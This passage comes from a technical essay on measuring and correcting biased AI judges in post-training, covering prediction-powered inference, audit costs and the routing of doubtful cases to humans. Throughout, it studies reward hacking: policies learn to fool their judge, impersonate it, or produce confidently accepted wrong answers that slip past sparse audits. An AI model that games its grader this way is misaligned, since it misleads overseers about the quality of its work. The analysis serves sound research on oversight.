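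Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story, used a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the policy failed to learn the task, but it can't fully explain the reward hacking. They tested only one of the three training set-ups this way and did not repeat the study with people.

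Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information on purpose, because people who evaluate long texts don't see everything either. This is partly fair, since a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed and the evaluators had three minutes. But the published paper presented the set-up as ordinary practice and did not mention the missing text. The human results still show that people accepted more wrong answers from these models, but they are weak evidence that human feedback has this effect when the policy and the grader both have the information they need.

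The dispute also affects how useful a cheap label is. Giving readers 15 minutes instead of three would take five times the labour and, at the top rate of $3 for three minutes, raise the cost of each label to $15. Readers with less time have to judge an answer by how convincing it sounds, as the reward model did, and a grader trained on their labels will learn to do the same.

This could weaken iterated retraining, which asks people to label the outputs that training has just made more persuasive. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, a fixed reward model supplied the labels in every round, so the labeling standard stayed the same whatever the outputs contained. If people's error rate instead rose from 31% to 46%, as it did for programs, a developer would need roughly 20 times as many labels to be equally confident in each verdict. Even that estimate assumes the errors are independent,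 and adding raters won't help if the same invented statistic convinces most of them.

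## Combining a few human labels with many AI grades

People can't grade every answer in a training run, but they can grade a random sample and measure how far the AI grades are off. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this idea into a general statistical method, building on older techniques from survey sampling. To estimate how often a policy's answers are good, a developer takes four steps:

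1. The AI judge grades a large set of answers, and the developer takes the average.
2. People and the judge both grade a much smaller random sample from the same source.
3. On that sample, the developer subtracts the average human grade from the judge's average grade. The difference is the judge's average error.
4. The developer subtracts this error from the average in step 1.

With $N$ answers in the large set and $n$ in the small one, the estimate is

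$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(f(x_j)-y_j\big)$$

where $f$ is the judge's grade and $y$ the human grade. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of 100,000 answers. In a random sample of 500, it accepts 405 (81%) and people accept 310 (62%). Its average error is 19 points, so the corrected estimate is 61%. The method makes no assumption about how good the judge is, because any bias appears in both terms and cancels. It does need both sets of answers to come from the same policy and the same mix of prompts.

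A biased judge therefore doesn't harm the estimate, but it may not improve it much either. Suppose that in the sample of 500, the judge accepted 110 answers that people rejected and rejected 15 that people accepted. The corrected estimate would then have a 95% margin of error of 4.1 points, compared with 4.3 points using the 500 human labels alone.

The method does better if it gives the AI grades less weight when they are less informative, as *PPI++* (2023) proposes. With a weight of λ and an unlimited supply of AI grades, the variance of the estimate is

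$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\mathrm{Var}(y) - 2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(f,y) + \lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(f)\Big)$$

This is smallest at $\lambda = \mathrm{Cov}(f,y)/\mathrm{Var}(f)$, where it equals $\mathrm{Var}(y)(1-r^2)/n$ and $r$ is the correlation between AI and human grades. Human labels alone give a variance of $\mathrm{Var}(y)/n$, so $n$ labels combined with AI grades are worth

$$\frac{n}{1-r^2}$$

labels without them. In the example, $r$ is about 0.46.

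| Correlation r | 500 human labels are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 549 |
| 0.46 | 635 |
| 0.7 | 980 |
| 0.9 | 2,632 |
| 0.95 | 5,128 |

At a correlation of 0.7, adding the AI grades improves the estimate only about as much as doubling the number of human labels. Without the adjustable weight, the AI grades can make the estimate worse. If AI and human grades vary equally, this happens whenever $r$ is below 0.5. The adjustable weight avoids this in large samples, but the developer has to estimate the weight from the same few labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for grades that follow a bell curve, the AI grades help only if $r$ is at least $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of human labels. This threshold is 0.1 with 102 labels and 0.2 with 27.

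### The limit of twice the data

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how high the correlation can be when the judge is no better than the model it grades. Let $b$ be the share of the model's answers that are right and $A$ the share of the judge's verdicts that are right. They prove that

$$\tfrac12 \le A \le b \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r^2 \le \tfrac12$$

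Under this condition, adding any number of AI grades helps at most as much as doubling the number of human labels. The paper also proves that no other unbiased method can do better if it samples answers uniformly and uses only the human labels and AI grades.

If a model's answers are right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts all of them is also right 90% of the time, but its grades have no correlation with the truth. The best judge with the same accuracy rejects every wrong answer and one in nine of the right ones. Its $r^2$ is 0.44, so each human label combined with many of its grades is worth 1.8 human labels used alone.

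In tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, the gain stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, the gain never reached two. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped on MMLU, but the gain stayed below two for the strongest models.

Dorner and colleagues describe several ways to exceed the limit. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can increase the effective number of human labels up to fourfold, and one that makes a tenth as many can increase it up to 20-fold. Such a judge is realistic where an answer is much easier to check than to find, or where a developer has enough data to train a specialised judge. The theorem also assumes uniform sampling, so a developer can get more from the same number of labels by choosing more carefully which answers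 people read. But when the researchers divided the answers into groups and sampled from each, AI grades still rarely more than doubled the effective number of human labels for the strongest models.

None of these exceptions helps if training has already corrupted the judge's grades. In the self-grading audit with hidden answers, even if the judge had accepted every correct answer, its grades could have increased the value of human labels by at most 11% before training and at most 2% afterwards.

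### Why each checkpoint needs its own labels

Another way to correct a pass rate is to measure the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates once and reuse them. Rearranging the straight-line formula from Cai and colleagues gives

$$\text{correctness} = \frac{\text{pass rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) develops this correction and shows when the uncorrected pass rate is too high or too low. If a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the pass rate is higher than the true accuracy for any policy that is right less than two thirds of the time, and lower for any policy that is right more often than that.

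Suppose a policy with 60% accuracy trains against this judge. The pass rate starts at 62%, and the formula correctly returns 60%. The policy then learns to exploit the judge, whose false-positive rate rises to 50%, while the policy's accuracy stays at 60%. The pass rate rises to 74%, and the formula, still using the old rates, returns 77%. The correction therefore increases the apparent improvement from 12 points to 17, although accuracy has not improved.

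*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) studies this problem across different agents instead of successive checkpoints. It cites an analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest attempts, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. In the paper's own partly simulated comparison of four agents, using the same pair of error rates for all four gave a bias of up to 24.5 points and never ranked them correctly in 250 trials. Random human audits of each agent kept the bias below 0.3 points.

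If an AI judge favors long answers, its verdicts alone can't show whether long answers are better or the judge is biased toward length. Correcting for bias using only those verdicts requires no extra data, but *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) concludes that any such correction rests on an assumption, which a few trusted labels can test for a particular judge and task.

### Correcting an average and correcting a reward

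Fresh human labels at each checkpoint let a developer see when a policy is exploiting its judge. In the last example, the pass rate rises by 12 points while the corrected estimate stays at 60%. But the labels correct only the average, and training uses the reward for each output. The judge still gives full marks to the wrong answers that fool it, so training still reinforces them.

Subtracting the average error from every reward doesn't change GRPO's advantages, because the group's mean falls by the same amount. Cai and colleagues instead convert each reward into an unbiased estimate of correctness, by subtracting the false-positive rate and dividing by the gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates. If those rates are 90% and 20%, an accepted answer gets 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.29, so correct answers average 1 and wrong ones average 0. This correction works for random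 errors but not for errors the policy learns to cause. A wrong answer that impersonates the judge and always passes gets 1.14 every time, more than the average correct answer.

Random errors may not need much correction. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* argues that post-training is robust to erroneous rewards. However, the paper measures success with a stronger AI verifier and does not examine which kinds of error do damage.

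A more promising approach corrects the training objective itself. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) did this for DPO in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*. Their method computes the DPO loss on a large set of AI-labelled pairs, then corrects it by the average change in loss when human labels replace AI labels on the pairs that have both. The correction depends on the policy, so it does more than subtract a constant. If the judge favours self-praise and people don't, the pairs where they disagree will push the policy away from self-praise.

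In their test, the researchers randomly reversed 40% of the labels, then restored the true labels for 20% of the pairs. A small model trained on the mixed labels to write positive film reviews beat its starting version in 83.9% of comparisons. It won 93.3% with the correction and 96.1% with true labels for every pair. *DeDPO* (2026) reports that a similar method for image models matched or exceeded training on human labels alone.

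As with ensembles, random reversals are the easiest errors to correct. The theory behind Xia and colleagues' method also assumes that the human-labelled pairs cover the answers that matter. If one pair in 1,000 contains a new trick, 2,000 human labels will include about two examples of it. They will include no examples of a trick that the policy discovers after the labels are collected.

In principle, random audits can also correct individual rewards. Suppose people check a random 1% of outputs, and the developer adds 100 times the difference between the human grade and the judge's grade to the reward for each checked output. A wrong answer that fools the judge then earns 1 if nobody checks it and −99 if someone does, so its average reward is zero. This removes the incentive to fool the judge but makes the rewards extremely noisy. GRPO also restores the incentive, because it divides by the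 spread of the scores in each group, which shrinks the large penalty. In a group with seven honest failures and one answer that fools the judge, the deceptive answer has an advantage of about +2.6 if nobody checks it and about −2.6 if someone does. Since people check only 1% of outputs, training reinforces the deceptive answer 99 times for each time it discourages it.

### What an audit costs

Even an audit that only measures the problem can take a lot of reading. Suppose a developer wants to detect a rise in the judge's false-positive rate from 10% to 15% between two checkpoints. The usual formula for comparing two proportions, with 5% significance and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, is

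$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big(0.10\times0.90+0.15\times0.85\big)}{(0.15-0.10)^2} \approx 680$$

wrong outputs at each checkpoint. For fifty checkpoints at ten minutes per label, that is about 5,700 hours. Nobody knows in advance which outputs are wrong, so people must read the correct ones too. If 60% are correct, the total is about 14,200 hours, and it grows as the policy improves.

Fifty comparisons at 5% significance would also produce two or three false alarms in a run where nothing had changed. Setting the threshold at 0.1% makes even one false alarm unlikely, but raises the required sample size from 680 to about 1,490.

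A sequential test takes far fewer labels because it stops as soon as the evidence is clear. The developer first measures the starting false-positive rate carefully, then keeps a running score at each later checkpoint. Each wrong output that the judge accepts adds ln(0.15/0.10), or about 0.41, to the score, and each one it rejects subtracts about 0.06. The test raises an alarm if the score reaches 6.7 and clears the checkpoint if it falls to −1.6, which can take as few as 29 rejections in a row. These limits keep false alarms to about 0.1% per checkpoint and give about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false-positive rate to 15%.

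On average, this test needs about 150 wrong outputs if the rate is still 10% and about 410 if it has risen to 15%. Testing fifty checkpoints where the rate has not risen would take about 1,200 hours. Adding 2,000 wrong outputs for the starting measurement brings the total to roughly 1,600 hours, or 3,900 hours if the correct outputs are included.

The test has to account for the stopping rule from the start. Ameur and colleagues simulated audits in which someone recalculated an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every one of 3,000 attempts. Only 53.5% of the audits had intervals that all contained the true value, compared with 99.5% when the intervals were designed for continuous checking, which made them wider. The guarantee behind those wider intervals holds for a frozen agent, so a developer can check as often as they like within one checkpoint but can't pool labels collected while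 the policy is changing.

Auditing ten checkpoints instead of fifty takes a fifth of the time. In a run of 1,200 steps, however, the audits would be 120 steps apart, and most of the policies that Wang and colleagues trained on planted biases took up a bias within 100 steps of finding it, so a policy could take one up between audits. A developer who saves every checkpoint can instead audit the first and last, and search for the start of the rise only if their results differ. Halving the interval each time finds it among fifty checkpoints with about six more audits, provided the rise persists. The eight audits take about 900 hours for the wrong outputs with the original test, but the compute used after the rise began is wasted.

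Looking only for large failures takes much less time. Detecting a rise from 10% to 30% requires about 60 wrong outputs per checkpoint, or 500 hours for all fifty checkpoints.

### Sending selected cases to people

Human labels are more useful when people check the outputs that the AI is most likely to have graded wrongly. Miranda and colleagues similarly proposed dividing preference data between human and AI raters in *Hybrid Preferences* (2024). In *RLTHF* (2025), Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues used a reward model to find the doubtful cases. They trained it on GPT-4o's labels for every pair of answers, then ranked the pairs by how strongly the reward model agreed with each label.

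GPT-4o was usually right where the two agreed strongly and usually wrong where they disagreed most strongly, so the researchers reversed those labels. People labelled the less clear cases near the bottom of the ranking. The researchers trained the next reward model on the AI labels that looked reliable and the human labels, including each human label several times so that the AI labels did not outweigh them. They then repeated the cycle.

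The table shows how often models trained on each set of labels beat their starting version, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

| Labels | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels for selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Labelling the selected pairs took only 6% to 7% as many human labels as full annotation. Xu and colleagues think their method beat full human labelling because it also removed some noise from the human labels. Repeating the cycle without new human labels brought almost no improvement.

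People may also label better with help from AI. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that labels from AI models guided by people agreed more closely with its reference labels than labels from either people or AI models working alone.

Routing uncertain cases to people depends on the judge being less confident when it is wrong. Suppose a judge is confident about 9,000 outputs and wrong on 5% of them, and unsure about 1,000 and wrong on 40%. Having people label the unsure cases corrects 400 errors and leaves 450. If the policy then learns a trick that the judge confidently accepts, the error rate among the confident cases might rise to 20%. That would leave 1,800 errors, but the cases sent to people would look the same as before. Having people also label a random sample of 200 confident cases would reveal the change, because the sample would contain about 40 errors instead of 10.

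Xu and colleagues checked fewer than one in 1,000 of the confident labels, which is fewer than 100 labels in a set of 100,000 pairs. If 1% of the confident labels were wrong, a random sample of 100 would include no wrong labels 37% of the time.

A judge's confidence is also less useful for spotting its errors when style misleads it. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests an inexpensive judge that settles the cases it is sure about and passes the rest to a stronger AI judge. Confidence was lower for a randomly chosen error than for a randomly chosen correct verdict 84% of the time when style gave no misleading cue, but 76% of the time on pairs designed so that style pointed to the wrong answer. Training against a judge tends to produce outputs whose style misleads it.

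Passing every case to more AI judges would not catch the confident errors either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three stronger language models graded 83 cases on which a similar judge had been confidently wrong. Their median verdict was the same wrong answer in 82 of those cases.

A developer can still audit doubtful cases more often, as long as every output has some chance of reaching a person. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets each output's chance of an audit according to how uncertain its human label seems, with a fixed minimum. It weights each label by the inverse of that chance, so an error in an output with a 2% chance of an audit counts fifty times. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human comparisons between chatbots, this method needed about 870 labels to reach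 a set precision, compared with about 1,100 for the best existing method. The estimate is valid however wrong the AI judge is, because it relies on the known audit chances rather than the judge's confidence. A low minimum saves labels when the judge's confidence is justified, but when it isn't, the estimate depends mostly on a few heavily weighted labels, and the developer needs many more labels to reach the same precision.
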